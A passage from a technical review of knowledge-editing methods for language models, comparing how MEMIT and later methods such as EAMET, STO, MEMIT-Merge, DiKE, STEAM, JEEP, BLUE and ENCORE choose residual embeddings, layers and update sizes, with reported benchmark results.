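EAMET beat MEMIT in only two of the eight comparisons, both on Qwen. One of them was ZsRE, where Dai and colleagues also found a large gain on a Qwen model. The test is only a partial replication, because it leaves out the three models on which EAMET gained most on CounterFact, and EAMET's published settings do not cover GPT-2 XL or GPT-J.

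The two groups disagree far more about how well MEMIT performs than about alignment. With 10,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT scored 90.1% on Qwen2.5-7B in one paper and 5.7% on the instruction-tuned version in the other. The scoring rules differ, but a gap this large suggests that the layers, λ or other settings also differ. Such differences can easily change the score more than aligning the residual embeddings does.

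### Should residual embeddings overlap less?

STO is based on a different theory, that edits share limited space and their residual embeddings should therefore overlap as little as possible. It adds one term to MEMIT's search, λ₁ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of r. This pushes small entries toward zero and leaves the large ones almost unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average size of the inner product between two residual embeddings fell from 541 to 251, while the targets predicted the new answers almost as well as before.

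The argument for less overlap starts from the updates Δ_a and Δ_b that two facts would produce alone:

⟨Δ_a, Δ_b⟩ = (r_aᵀr_b)(v_aᵀv_b)

The left-hand side is the sum of the products of the two matrices' corresponding entries, and v_a and v_b depend only on the keys and the preserved knowledge. If the residual embeddings are orthogonal, so are the updates. But one edit can still affect the other fact, because the update for b adds r_b(v_bᵀk_a) to the output for a, and the length of this vector does not depend on r_a. For two facts whose keys had a cosine similarity of 0.9, orthogonal residual embeddings left a larger reconstruction error than identical ones. The formula describes how much the updates add up in the weights, which is more relevant to damage to other knowledge than to whether the model produces the new facts. Chen and colleagues note that orthogonal updates do not guarantee that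 other behavior is preserved.

For most pairs of facts in CounterFact, the two theories call for nearly the same residual embeddings. The average cosine between keys is a few hundredths in most models, so residual embeddings that match the keys are also nearly orthogonal. The theories differ on facts with similar keys, because EAMET would give those facts similar residual embeddings. ZsRE has more such facts, and STO beat EAMET there on all three models. That counts against EAMET, but the scores do not separate facts with repeated subjects from the others, and Chen and colleagues did not report misalignment scores for STO.

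STO also raised AlphaEdit's accuracy on CounterFact with GPT-2 XL from 86.8% to 99.2%. As with AlphaEdit-Aligned, better targets improved results without a change to the update formula, but STO does not use the keys.

Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, divide an update into an activation vector, which determines the inputs that trigger it, and an influence vector, which determines what it adds. They attribute the declining success of sequential editing to both activation by the wrong inputs and overlap among the influence vectors, and argue that earlier methods neglected the overlap.

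### Facts that share a sentence pattern

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, blame the concepts and sentence patterns that facts share. They used MEMIT to edit groups of 100 facts in LLaMA-3-8B. The success rate was 86% for random facts from ZsRE, but 71% for French sentences of the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", 64% for equivalent Chinese sentences and 56% for a mixture of the two languages. AlphaEdit showed a similar decline.

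Like the twin-city prompts, the capital prompts have the same words before each subject, so similar keys could explain the result equally well. Similar keys are harder to use as an explanation for the mixed group, which did worst even though using two languages should make its keys less alike on average. The capitals and the random facts also differ in more than sentence pattern, since they come from different sources and may differ in how strongly the model encodes the old answers.

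Yu and colleagues' remedy, ORE, takes the difference between the internal states for the new and old statements and removes the directions that similar sentences share. It then trains a small module to add the remaining vector to the residual stream, without changing the original weights. With 2,000 edits on LLaMA-3-8B, ORE reached 94.2% efficacy on ZsRE, against 87.1% for MEMIT. Because ORE replaces the whole editing mechanism, the gain does not show that shared directions limited MEMIT.

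### Failures that need no conflict between facts

A fact can also receive too little of its intended change for reasons unrelated to its neighbors. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) starts from the share of the change that a fact receives when it is edited alone. This share is ρ/(1 + ρ), where, for MEMIT, ρ is the whitened similarity of the fact's key with itself. The search for the target ignores this share, so the update can deliver almost all of the intended change for some facts but only a small part of it for others.

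Across 500 edits, the 95th percentile of ρ was 48.9 times the 5th percentile on ZsRE, and 4 to 5 times on CounterFact. If ρ ranged from 0.2 to 9.8, for example, the delivered share would range from 17% to 91%. EAMET's score does not reflect such differences because cosines do not depend on the length of a key. A fact with perfect alignment but a small ρ would still receive little of its intended change.

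This account complements the misalignment theory because reconstruction error depends on both the values of ρ and the similarities between different facts. MetaKE handles the differences in ρ by computing an approximate update during the search and adjusting the target based on what that update would produce.

*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) attributes the problem to how methods spread one target over several layers. It instead calculates the targets by running forward through the edited layers, so that each target is compatible with those for earlier layers. Both this method and the separate residuals for each layer proposed by Li, Wang and colleagues improve editing, but neither brings the similarities between facts closer to the similarities between their keys.

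### Aligning the keys and leaving the residuals

EAMET moves residual embeddings toward the pattern of the keys. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, using the same facts in different languages. If ROME edits a fact in English, a prompt in another language receives the change αr₁, where α is the retrieval fraction between the two keys and r₁ is the English residual embedding. An edit made directly in the other language would use its own residual embedding, r₂, so the mismatch is r₂ − αr₁.

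Llama-3.1-8B was trained to have similar internal states at the subject across translations, and the English edits were then repeated. The table shows the results on CounterFact, where an edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one.

| Language of the test prompt | Retrieval fraction: before → after | Efficacy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 72.6% → 61.2% |
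| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 49.6% → 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 46.7% → 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 33.6% → 39.5% |

The keys matched far better in every language, but efficacy rose clearly only in Urdu and Chinese, and it fell in German. The component of r₂ orthogonal to r₁ was still 86% to 96% as long as r₁. Verma and colleagues conclude that matching keys are not enough when the two languages need different changes.

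The size of the mismatch only weakly predicted how much worse edits made in English performed than edits made in the test language, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.22. This may be because two separate searches can find very different residual embeddings that make a model give the same answer, so a large distance between r₁ and r₂ does not prove that r₁ would fail. The edits were also weak to begin with, since ROME succeeded on only 50.8% of the English prompts themselves before the alignment training.

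## Editing several facts about one subject

Keys are most similar when the edited facts share a subject. In *MEMIT-Merge* (2025), Dong, Shen and Xia consider a batch with two edits, "John Smith now plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England". MEMIT computes both keys at "Smith", before the model has processed "plays" or "comes from", so the two keys are identical.

Dong and colleagues measured the average Euclidean distance between the keys of a batch in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For sentences of the form "John Smith's father is Bob", each with a different relation, the distance was 0. With a different person in each sentence, it was 25.8. When the relation comes before the name, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is Bob", the token "Smith" can attend to "father", and the average distance between keys for facts about John Smith rose to 10.5.

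Rewording the prompt changes the key much less than changing the subject does. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* compared the keys that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced for a statement, a question and an instruction about the same fact. The average cosine similarity between these keys was 0.88 to 0.92, versus 0.04 between keys for different subjects.

### A joint edit returns the average

When m facts share one key, MEMIT's update gives all of them the same change:

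Δk = ma/(1 + ma) × (r₁ + … + r_m)/m

Both facts receive the average of their residual embeddings, slightly reduced. If a = 2, where a = kᵀC_p⁻¹k as before, the basketball edit alone would receive 0.67r₁. In a batch with the England edit, both facts receive 0.40r₁ + 0.40r₂. If an answer changes once it receives half of its intended change, as in the earlier invented example, each edit would succeed alone, but both would fail in the batch.

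Lowering λ cannot solve this. It raises a, but each coefficient only approaches 0.5, so each fact still has an error half the length of r₁ − r₂. Editing more layers does not help either, because the residual stream at "Smith" is the same for both prompts in every layer.

Dong and colleagues tested the effect with 100 relations from Wikidata. In one version of their dataset, all 100 facts are about John Smith, and in the other, each fact is about a different person. When all the facts were about John Smith, MEMIT's success rate fell sharply at a batch size of two and was below 50% at ten. When each fact was about a different person, the success rate hardly changed at batch sizes up to 100.

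They also compared batches with average key distances of about 0, 10 and 25, and success rose with the distance. This supports their explanation, but there were only three groups, and the sentences in the middle group also had a different word order.

### Merging the values

MEMIT-Merge, the remedy in the same paper, searches for one value v for all the facts about a subject. It minimizes the sum of their losses:

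Σⱼ −log P_v(oⱼ | s, rⱼ)

Here rⱼ is the j-th relation, not a residual embedding, and oⱼ is its new answer. The update formula stays the same. The table lists success rates for batches of 100 facts.

| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99% | 38% | 71% |
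| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99% | 31% | 67% |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 90% for MEMIT-Merge, but that figure is for smaller batches, where MEMIT still succeeded about half the time. MEMIT's scores in the table may also be close to an unedited model's. PMET scored 23% to 26% on the one-subject batches in all four models. Dong and colleagues give no scores for unedited models, but *Beyond the Covariance Trap* reports scores of 22% and 26% before editing on a different set of same-subject facts.

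When 100 facts share one residual embedding and a = 2, each fact receives 99.5% of the intended change. The remaining failures therefore probably come from the search for one vector that produces 100 different answers.

Paraphrases were harder. When the edited facts shared one subject, MEMIT-Merge succeeded on 32% to 44% of paraphrases, whereas MEMIT succeeded on 77% to 91% when the facts had different subjects. The paraphrases put the relation before the subject's name, so they also change the key.

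### Edits made one after another

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) studies both joint and sequential edits. CounterFact averages only 1.1 records per subject, so the paper introduces a benchmark, S²RKE, with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. It tests six methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject. Fine-tuning and the other methods showed little difference, but they were less successful in general, so their success rates had less room to fall.

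The researchers then compared sequences whose first and last edits had the same subject with sequences in which those subjects differed. The first edit scored much lower when the subjects matched. They also used MEMIT to insert two facts into GPT-J. When the facts had the same subject, the cosine between their keys was close to 1 and the first edit succeeded far less often, whether the facts were inserted sequentially or jointly. To count as successful, an edit only had to make the new answer more probable than the old one.

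As with any similar keys, a joint update spreads the loss over both facts, while sequential editing puts it on the earlier one. The second search starts from a model that already contains the basketball edit, but it tests its new vector only on the England prompt and a general prompt such as "John Smith is a", so it can choose a vector that changes the answer about sport.

### EAMET's results for shared subjects

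Dai and colleagues followed the coefficients β_ij for two subjects as they added facts to the batch. A fact's own coefficient fell steadily, while those of other facts about the same subject grew. Coefficients between different subjects stayed negligible. If H is the matrix C_p + KKᵀ before fact j joins the batch, adding that fact changes the coefficient of fact i to

β_ii − (k_iᵀH⁻¹k_j)²/(1 + k_jᵀH⁻¹k_j)

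The subtracted term is never negative, so a new fact can only lower β_ii.

One experiment edited 10,000 ZsRE facts and measured efficacy only on those whose subject had several facts in the batch. EAMET had the highest efficacy in nearly every group on LLaMA2-7B, Deepseek-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its efficacy stayed stable as the number of facts per subject increased, while that of the other methods declined. This supports alignment better than the comparisons between whole datasets do, because it concerns the facts whose keys are most alike.

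For identical keys, EAMET's goal is almost the same as MEMIT-Merge's, because the keys have a cosine of 1 and perfect alignment requires residual embeddings that point in the same direction. But MEMIT-Merge fits one vector to all the prompts together, while EAMET finds one residual embedding at a time and never revises the earlier ones. If the basketball edit comes first, EAMET must then find a vector that produces the England answer and is similar to the basketball vector, which stays fixed. Dai and colleagues did not compare EAMET with MEMIT-Merge, so it is unclear which works better. ZsRE may also be an easier test than John Smith's 100 facts, because it inserts correct answers that the model may already have partly learned.

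### Whether one value can give different answers

Alignment and merging can work only if a single vector produces every answer. Such a vector is possible because the model combines the subject with the relation later. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) explains that autoregressive models, which predict text from left to right, collect a subject's attributes at the subject's position and select the relevant one at the end of the prompt. The vector at "Smith" can therefore contain both "basketball" and "England", as long as the later layers extract only "basketball" when the prompt is about sport.

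A simplified linear model shows when a single change r can make both edits. Suppose the prompt about sport gives "basketball" if u₁ᵀr is at least t, and the prompt about origin gives "England" if u₂ᵀr is at least t. The unit vectors u₁ and u₂ represent how the later layers use r for each prompt. If u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal, r = t(u₁ + u₂) satisfies both conditions. Its length is 1.41t, and for 100 mutually orthogonal directions it would be 10t. If u₁ and u₂ are opposite, no r satisfies both conditions.

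Separate searches for the two facts might find r₁ = tu₁ and r₂ = tu₂. MEMIT delivers at most their average, which gives each prompt only half of what it needs, so both edits can fail even when their answers are compatible. A merged search avoids this by finding the combined vector at full strength.

Some measurements suggest that different relations are compatible in this sense. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* used 200 samples from S²RKE to compare the gradients that different relations of one subject produce during the search for the value, and found average cosines between 0.04 and 0.08. A small step that makes one answer more probable therefore has little effect on another, but this need not hold for the large changes an edit makes.

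The combined value is more fragile, however. The researchers added random noise to it and measured how much the model could tolerate while still usually giving the right answer. The average limit was 92.9 for isolated edits and 23.3 for merged ones. Changing a statement into another form, such as a question or an instruction, shifted the edited layer's output by 26.1 on average, slightly more than the merged edits could tolerate. The comparison is rough because a change of wording does not move the output in a random direction. But it fits the results on instruction-style questions:

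| Model | Unedited | MEMIT | MEMIT-Merge | RoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 50.5% | 75.5% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.4% | 35.9% | 75.1% | 87.3% |

RoSE, the paper's own method, averages the gradients from several phrasings of each fact and replaces C in the update formula with the identity matrix, which reduced the average shift to 17.4. Like MEMIT-Merge, it has to insert all of a subject's new facts together, so it is unsuitable for adding facts about John Smith to a model a few at a time.

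### Harm to unedited facts about the subject

Even a single edit affects every other fact about its subject. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ROME edited LLaMA-3-8B to make Amsterdam the head of government of Oman. The edited model also named Amsterdam as Oman's capital, because the later layers retrieved the new object at "Oman" and used it for the wrong relation. Standard specificity prompts miss such errors because they are about other subjects.

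To measure it, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called FINE-KED. Each of its 3,085 edits comes with a question about an unrelated fact with the same subject. The table gives the percentage of these questions the model answered correctly. Every method in the table inserted at least 97% of the new facts.

| Method | GPT-J | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 87.6% | 80.9% |
| ROME | 50.3% | 53.0% |
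| MEMIT | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| MEMIT with three protected facts | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| DiKE | 71.3% | 70.6% |

AlphaEdit offers limited protection here because it relies on keys from general text, whereas the questions use nearly the same key as the edit. Harm did not increase steadily with the similarity of the relations. On LLaMA-3-8B, MEMIT scored 64.6% for the least similar relations, 54.9% for the middle group and 62.6% for the most similar.

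DiKE, their method, tries to separate the part of the subject's representation that concerns the edited relation from the rest. It trains a small network that takes the internal states for the subject and the relation and produces two vectors. The "related" vector has to support the fact being edited, and the "unrelated" vector has to support other facts about the subject. A second network must be able to rebuild the original representation from both. To make an edit, DiKE changes only the related vector, rebuilds the representation and uses it to calculate v∗. It then modifies MEMIT's update:

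Δ_DiKE = (W₃ᵀW₃ + I)⁻¹Δ_MEMIT

where W₃ is the matrix through which the subject's representation affects the unrelated vector. The new factor shrinks the update in directions that would change this vector.

This factor multiplies Δ_MEMIT on the left, so it changes what the layer adds but not which keys trigger the addition. A question about Oman's capital still retrieves the edit, but the added vector should have less effect on the answer. DiKE prevented a little under half of the damage that MEMIT caused, and it worked for subjects and relations missing from the network's training data.

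DiKE's efficacy stayed close to 100% on most models in batches of up to eight edits to one subject. However, FINE-KED's prompts put the relation before the subject, as in "The name of the capital city of Oman is", so the keys for different relations are not identical. The result therefore does not show that DiKE can store eight values at one key.

Another approach is to name the facts an edit should preserve. MEMIT with three protected facts does this while searching for the value, and it did better than plain MEMIT but worse than DiKE. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also uses explicit constraints. For an edit that changes the US president, it protects the country's capital, currency, language and continent. Such a list can cover only the relations that someone thought to include.

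### Putting the relation into the key

If the key depended on the relation, the two facts about John Smith could have separate values. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked words and can attend in both directions, work this way. Guo and colleagues found that in one such model, LLaDA-8B, the first attention layer carries the wording of the relation to the subject's position before the MLP layers retrieve the fact. When they let the subject's tokens attend only to the relation in that layer, 84% of the layer's causal effect remained.

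But a key that contains the relation also changes when the relation is reworded. Guo and colleagues found that an edit made from one sentence transferred poorly to paraphrases, so they averaged keys over versions of the sentence with different words masked. ROME's key avoids this problem when the relation follows the subject, but then all of the subject's relations have to share one value. In November 2026, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* still listed editing several relations of one subject as an open problem.

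## How an edited fact travels through the later layers

Even when the key matches and the edited layer adds the whole change, that change sits at the subject's last token, usually several tokens before the model has to answer. The later layers must carry it to the end of the prompt and turn it into a word. If they process it differently from a genuine fact, the model may give the new answer but be unable to reason from it.

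### How a model recalls a genuine fact

The usual account of recall comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They studied about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and a similar number for GPT-J.

In the early and middle layers, the residual stream at the last subject token accumulates information about the subject. Researchers measured this by passing the stream through the output matrix, taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counting how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose from layer to layer and reached nearly 50%. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The model's initial token embeddings contain much less of this information. Even for the best token in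 a subject's name, the share averaged only 19% in GPT-2 XL and 29% in GPT-J. The researchers then switched off parts of the model and found that the early MLP layers were the main source of the added information.

Attention then moves the answer to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the last token from attending to the subject in a window of middle or upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, but in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last token first, and attention uses it to extract the matching attribute of the subject. They observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions. The attention heads involved often encoded links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, which an edit to an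 MLP layer doesn't change.

The relative contribution of attention and MLP layers to factual recall varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, the early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than the MLP layers do.

ROME and MEMIT write "Antarctica" into the residual stream at the token "ia" and rely on the extraction step in later layers to retrieve it when the prompt requires a continent.

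### Edited facts next to genuine ones

Jeong and colleagues tested whether edited facts follow this route in their 2025 study of STEAM. They took 1,000 CounterFact cases in which the model completed the original fact correctly and the original and new answers were both single tokens. For each edit, they collected reference facts from Wikidata that share the new answer. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to London, one reference fact is that the River Thames flows through London. They kept only the reference facts that the model could complete by itself, then recorded the residual stream at the last token of every prompt at each layer.

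They first reduced these vectors to three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In plots for GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the reference facts spread out gradually from layer to layer. The edited fact follows a separate path from the middle layers onward.

The second comparison used the logit lens, which passes an intermediate residual stream through the output matrix as if the model ended at that layer. The probability of the answer rose gradually for reference facts, but for edited facts it rose sharply from the middle layers and soon leveled off. Jeong and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut that triggers the new answer and bypasses the model's normal reasoning.

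For the third, they averaged the residual streams of up to 64 reference facts, balanced across relations, to get an "anchor" for each layer. They then measured the cosine similarity between the anchor for "London" and the Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-J, before and after a ROME edit. The two curves were identical up to the edited layer and then separated. But after the edit, the similarity still declined gradually, much as it had before, even though the model was now going to answer "London" instead of "Paris".

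### How isolated edited facts really are

The PCA plots are the weakest evidence. They show individual examples and keep only three of the 4,096 dimensions in GPT-J's residual stream. A modest difference can look like a wide gap if it lies along one of those three.

Each anchor is an average over prompts with different relations, such as "Big Ben is located in" and "River Thames flows through", so any single fact will differ from it. The comparison needs the similarity between the anchor and a genuine London fact left out of the average as a baseline, but Jeong and colleagues compare the edited prompt only with the unedited one. Some distance from the anchor is also desirable, because the edit should leave the model's other knowledge of the Eiffel Tower intact, and most of that knowledge concerns Paris.

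The logit-lens result is stronger because it averages over all the cases and tracks the answer itself. But Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that edited answers also end up with unnaturally high probabilities. Unedited Llama-3-8B recalled facts with an average probability of 0.49. After single edits, the new answer averaged 0.99 with EMMET, 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.75 with AlphaEdit. A probability that ends at 0.99 has to climb more steeply across the layers than one that ends at 0.49, even if the model processes both facts the same way.

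Gupta and colleagues reduced this excess by stopping the search for the value once the new answer was the most probable next token for every prompt in the search. This lowered EMMET's average to 0.61, close to that of a genuine fact. A logit-lens comparison with edits made this way would show how much of the sharp rise comes from excess strength and how much from a different route.

### Pulling an edited fact toward the anchor

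STEAM adds a third term to ROME's search for the value:

L = L_answer + L_KL + λ × (1/N) Σ_l [1 − cos(hˡ, φˡ)]

The first two terms come from ROME. In the third, hˡ is the residual stream at layer l with the candidate value in place, φˡ is the anchor, and the sum runs over N middle layers. Jeong and colleagues used layers 13 to 17 and λ = 5. The weight-update formula is unchanged.

The table gives portability on CounterFactPlus for edits made one at a time.

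| Model | ROME → with STEAM | r-ROME → with STEAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 32.4% → 37.0% | 31.9% → 36.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 45.4% → 47.4% | 44.8% → 47.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.8% → 45.9% | 41.7% → 47.4% |

Portability rose in all six comparisons, by 2.0 to 5.7 points, while efficacy stayed above 99%. Adding STEAM to PMET on GPT-J produced gains of 1.0 to 2.2 points, with no clear trend between single edits and a batch of 816.

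The edited facts also moved closer to the anchors, but the loss directly rewards that. The gain in portability is more informative because the search doesn't use the reasoning questions, but it is small. In two tests of how to set up STEAM, the same configuration on GPT-J (λ = 5, layers 13 to 18) had portability scores of 37.0% and 35.7%, a 1.3-point difference that is more than half the size of the smallest gain in the table. Portability was highest, at 37.9%, when the aligned layers were 18 to 23, where the residual stream is closer to the final output. The benefit may therefore come partly from a clearer representation of the answer rather than a more natural route to it.

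Even with STEAM, the models failed more than half of the reasoning questions. For example, one edit changes the maker of Skype from Microsoft to Apple, and the model is then asked who founded the company that created Skype. It has to work out "Apple" and then retrieve Apple's founders. According to Geva and colleagues, the layers that add information about a subject mostly come before those that extract an answer, so "Apple" may appear too late for a second lookup. The same difficulty would arise with a genuine fact. Jeong and colleagues don't report how often the unedited models answer such questions correctly about genuine facts, so we can't tell how many of the failures are due to editing.

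The method also depends on the model having learned other facts with the new answer, and there would be none if that answer were a newly founded company. Jeong and colleagues left out every edit with fewer than 32 of these reference facts, which removed 94 to 215 of the 1,031 records, depending on the model.

### Attention carries the new answer too

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) splits the log-probability of the new answer into contributions from each attention and MLP layer and compares these before and after successful edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B. Attention in the middle and late layers supplied most of the increase. This suggests that edited facts don't bypass normal recall, because attention should matter less if they did. The result held for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.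 A model thus uses the same broad set of layers to produce the answer whether the fact is in its prompt or was written into an MLP matrix.

The strength of the signal does look abnormal. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to measure how much each component adds to the answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer's contribution was 0.13 for original facts and 4.55 after ROME edits, about 35 times as large. Attention contributions jumped in the following layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the increase at the edited layer was modest, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT showed the same pattern as ROME. The MLP layers after the edited layer contributed about as much for edited facts as for original ones.

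Holmov and colleagues concluded that edits succeed because of the extra attention, and tested this with a mask that sets about 10% of the edited matrix's weights to zero. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits to restore the original answers, and it also removed the surge in attention. When they kept the mask in place during new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Most edits therefore seem to need the blocked weights, though more than a third succeeded without them. The mask removes the original weights at those positions as well as the changes, so the result doesn't isolate attention as the cause. The evidence from Llama-3.2-3B is also weaker than that from GPT-2 XL. The edited answers in Llama had an average probability of only 0.0002, far too low for the model to output them, which suggests a problem with the measurement.

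These results suggest that the edited fact takes the ordinary route through attention, which is a simpler explanation than a separate path. On this explanation, the vector at the subject is so strong that attention transfers far more of it than it would for a genuine fact. This could also explain the sharp rise that Jeong and colleagues saw.

Intervening directly on this route does not reliably help a model reason. Cao and colleagues built a method called MEGA, which shifts the attention outputs and the residual stream in the middle and late layers without changing the weights. On LLaMA-2-7B, MEGA answered fewer questions than ROME on one kind of multi-step question (7% against 20%) and more on another (25% against 4%). It also inserted fewer of the facts (82% against 99%).

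### Where to write the new answer

Locate-then-edit methods choose which layers to edit by studying how a model recalls the original answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues objected to this reasoning in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (AAAI 2025). Causal tracing and similar probes disturb part of the model and measure how the probability of its answer changes. This works for the original answer, "Europe", but can't work for the new answer, "Antarctica", which has almost no probability to lose. The probes therefore find the layers that matter for recalling the old fact, and an edit may need different ones.

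Their alternative compares the two answers in the unedited model. They ran 10,000 prompts through LLaMA-7B, applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded each answer's rank among all tokens.

In the low layers, the original answer rises in the ranking at the last subject token, while the new answer hardly moves. In the middle layers, both rise sharply at the end of the prompt. Attention seems to bring in any answer that fits the relation, so "Antarctica" would rise along with "Europe" because both are continents. Early in the high layers, the model raises the probability of the original answer, and the new one falls back. Shi and colleagues conclude that an edit should change the low and high layers, where the two answers diverge, and can leave the middle layers unchanged.

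The JEEP method searches for two vectors together, one for the last subject token in the low layers and one for the last token of the prompt in the high layers. The table shows results for 10,000 CounterFact edits in LLaMA-7B. An edit counted as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one.

| Layers edited | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low only | 98.4% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
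| High only | 89.8% | 56.6% | 60.7% |
| Both (JEEP) | 99.8% | 85.4% | 75.7% |

Editing both regions gave the best efficacy and generalization, but editing only the low layers came close. Once the low layers supply the new answer, the unedited high layers mostly promote it. The objection to the probes is sound, since finding where a model recalls "Europe" need not show where to write "Antarctica". Cao and colleagues make a related point, citing earlier work which found that causal tracing poorly predicts the best layers to edit. But contrasting the two answers in an unedited model doesn't settle where to edit either. It shows where the new answer falls behind, and a strong enough change in earlier layers may prevent that.

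The two updates also depend on each other when they are searched for together. When Shi and colleagues searched for both vectors but wrote only the low one into the weights, efficacy was 95.4%, lower than when they searched for that vector alone. When they wrote only the high one, efficacy was 36.5%.

In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) question the use of one fixed set of layers for every fact. Their method uses a measure of statistical dependence to choose layers for each new piece of knowledge, and they report improvements of up to 14% in average accuracy.

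### Dividing the change among layers

In MEMIT, Meng and colleagues have layer l supply 1/(L − l + 1) of whatever is still missing from the target, where L is the last edited layer. The residual stream carries each change forward to layer L, but the layers in between also read the changed stream, so their outputs change too. The search for the target doesn't account for this effect because it changes the stream only after layer L. Since each layer's share depends on what is still missing, an error in an early layer adds to the change that later layers must supply.

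PMET divides the remaining change by the square root of L − l + 1 at each layer, as does JEEP in its low layers. If each layer's part carried through without distortion, MEMIT would give each of GPT-J's six edited layers 17% of the total change, while the square root would give them 41%, 26%, 16%, 9%, 5% and 2%, from earliest to last. In LLaMA-7B, JEEP's efficacy was 99.8% with the square root and 98.8% with an even division.

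Li and colleagues showed that an even division across the layers can be unnecessary. They computed a separate residual embedding for each layer, updating that layer before starting on the next, and stopped each search once the loss was low enough. In Llama 3 8B, the search took 25 steps for the first of the five layers, 11 for the second, fewer than one on average for the third and none for the last two. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL followed a similar pattern. The first two layers could therefore make almost all of the change needed for the edit, provided each received a vector computed for it.

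This is why their remedy, BLUE, can limit its edits to the first and last of the usual layers. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, MEMIT's efficacy was 65.7% with the even division and 99.6% with BLUE, and its specificity rose from 51.6% to 83.8%. On GPT-J, where MEMIT already had an efficacy of 98.6%, BLUE added only about one point but raised specificity from 63.6% to 74.6%. Li and colleagues took the results for plain MEMIT from an earlier paper, so differences in setup may account for part of the gap.

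BLUE also reduced side effects on other text. After 3,000 edits with plain MEMIT, Llama 3 8B had lost almost all of its ability on six general language tasks, but it retained that ability well with BLUE. The final internal states for 1,000 unrelated factual prompts shifted less with BLUE too.

### How repeated edits enlarge a layer's output

A single edit adds a strong vector only where the key matches, but after thousands of edits, the output of the edited layers grows on ordinary text as well. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, changing layers 4 to 8. They tracked the norm of each edited matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm rose with every update and ended at more than 10 times its original value with MEMIT and about twice its original value with AlphaEdit.

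They then ran 30,000 Wikipedia examples through the model and compared the lengths of the vectors that each attention and MLP layer adds to the residual stream. The vectors from layer 8 made up 1% of the total length before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. After MEMIT, the vectors from the five edited layers together made up 85%.

The model rescales the final residual stream to a standard length before applying the output matrix, so when a few of the vectors in the sum grow, the others have less effect on the output. Suppose the edited layers add one vector and the rest of the model adds another of equal length, orthogonal to the first. After rescaling to length 1, each has a length of 0.71. If the edited layers' vector becomes 10 times as long, the other vector's length after rescaling falls to 0.10, and most of its contribution to the output is lost.

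Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" and describe it as a hidden trick by which the methods succeed. The steady growth alone doesn't support that description. For any update,

‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖²

and if Δ is unrelated to W, the middle term is close to zero and the norm has to rise. The amount of growth is more surprising. To reach 10 times the original norm in 100 batches, updates unrelated to one another would each have to be about as large as the original matrix. If they all pointed in the same direction, each could be about a tenth of that size. Either the updates became enormous, or many of them pushed the same way.

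The remedy provides better evidence. ENCORE, as Gupta and colleagues call it, stops the search early and adds a penalty on the size of the update:

Δ = RKᵀ(C_p + KKᵀ + λ_n I)⁻¹

MEMIT's own penalty, C_p, barely restrains directions that ordinary keys seldom use, so an update can become large there at little cost. The new term λ_n I restrains every direction equally. These are the results after all 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B:

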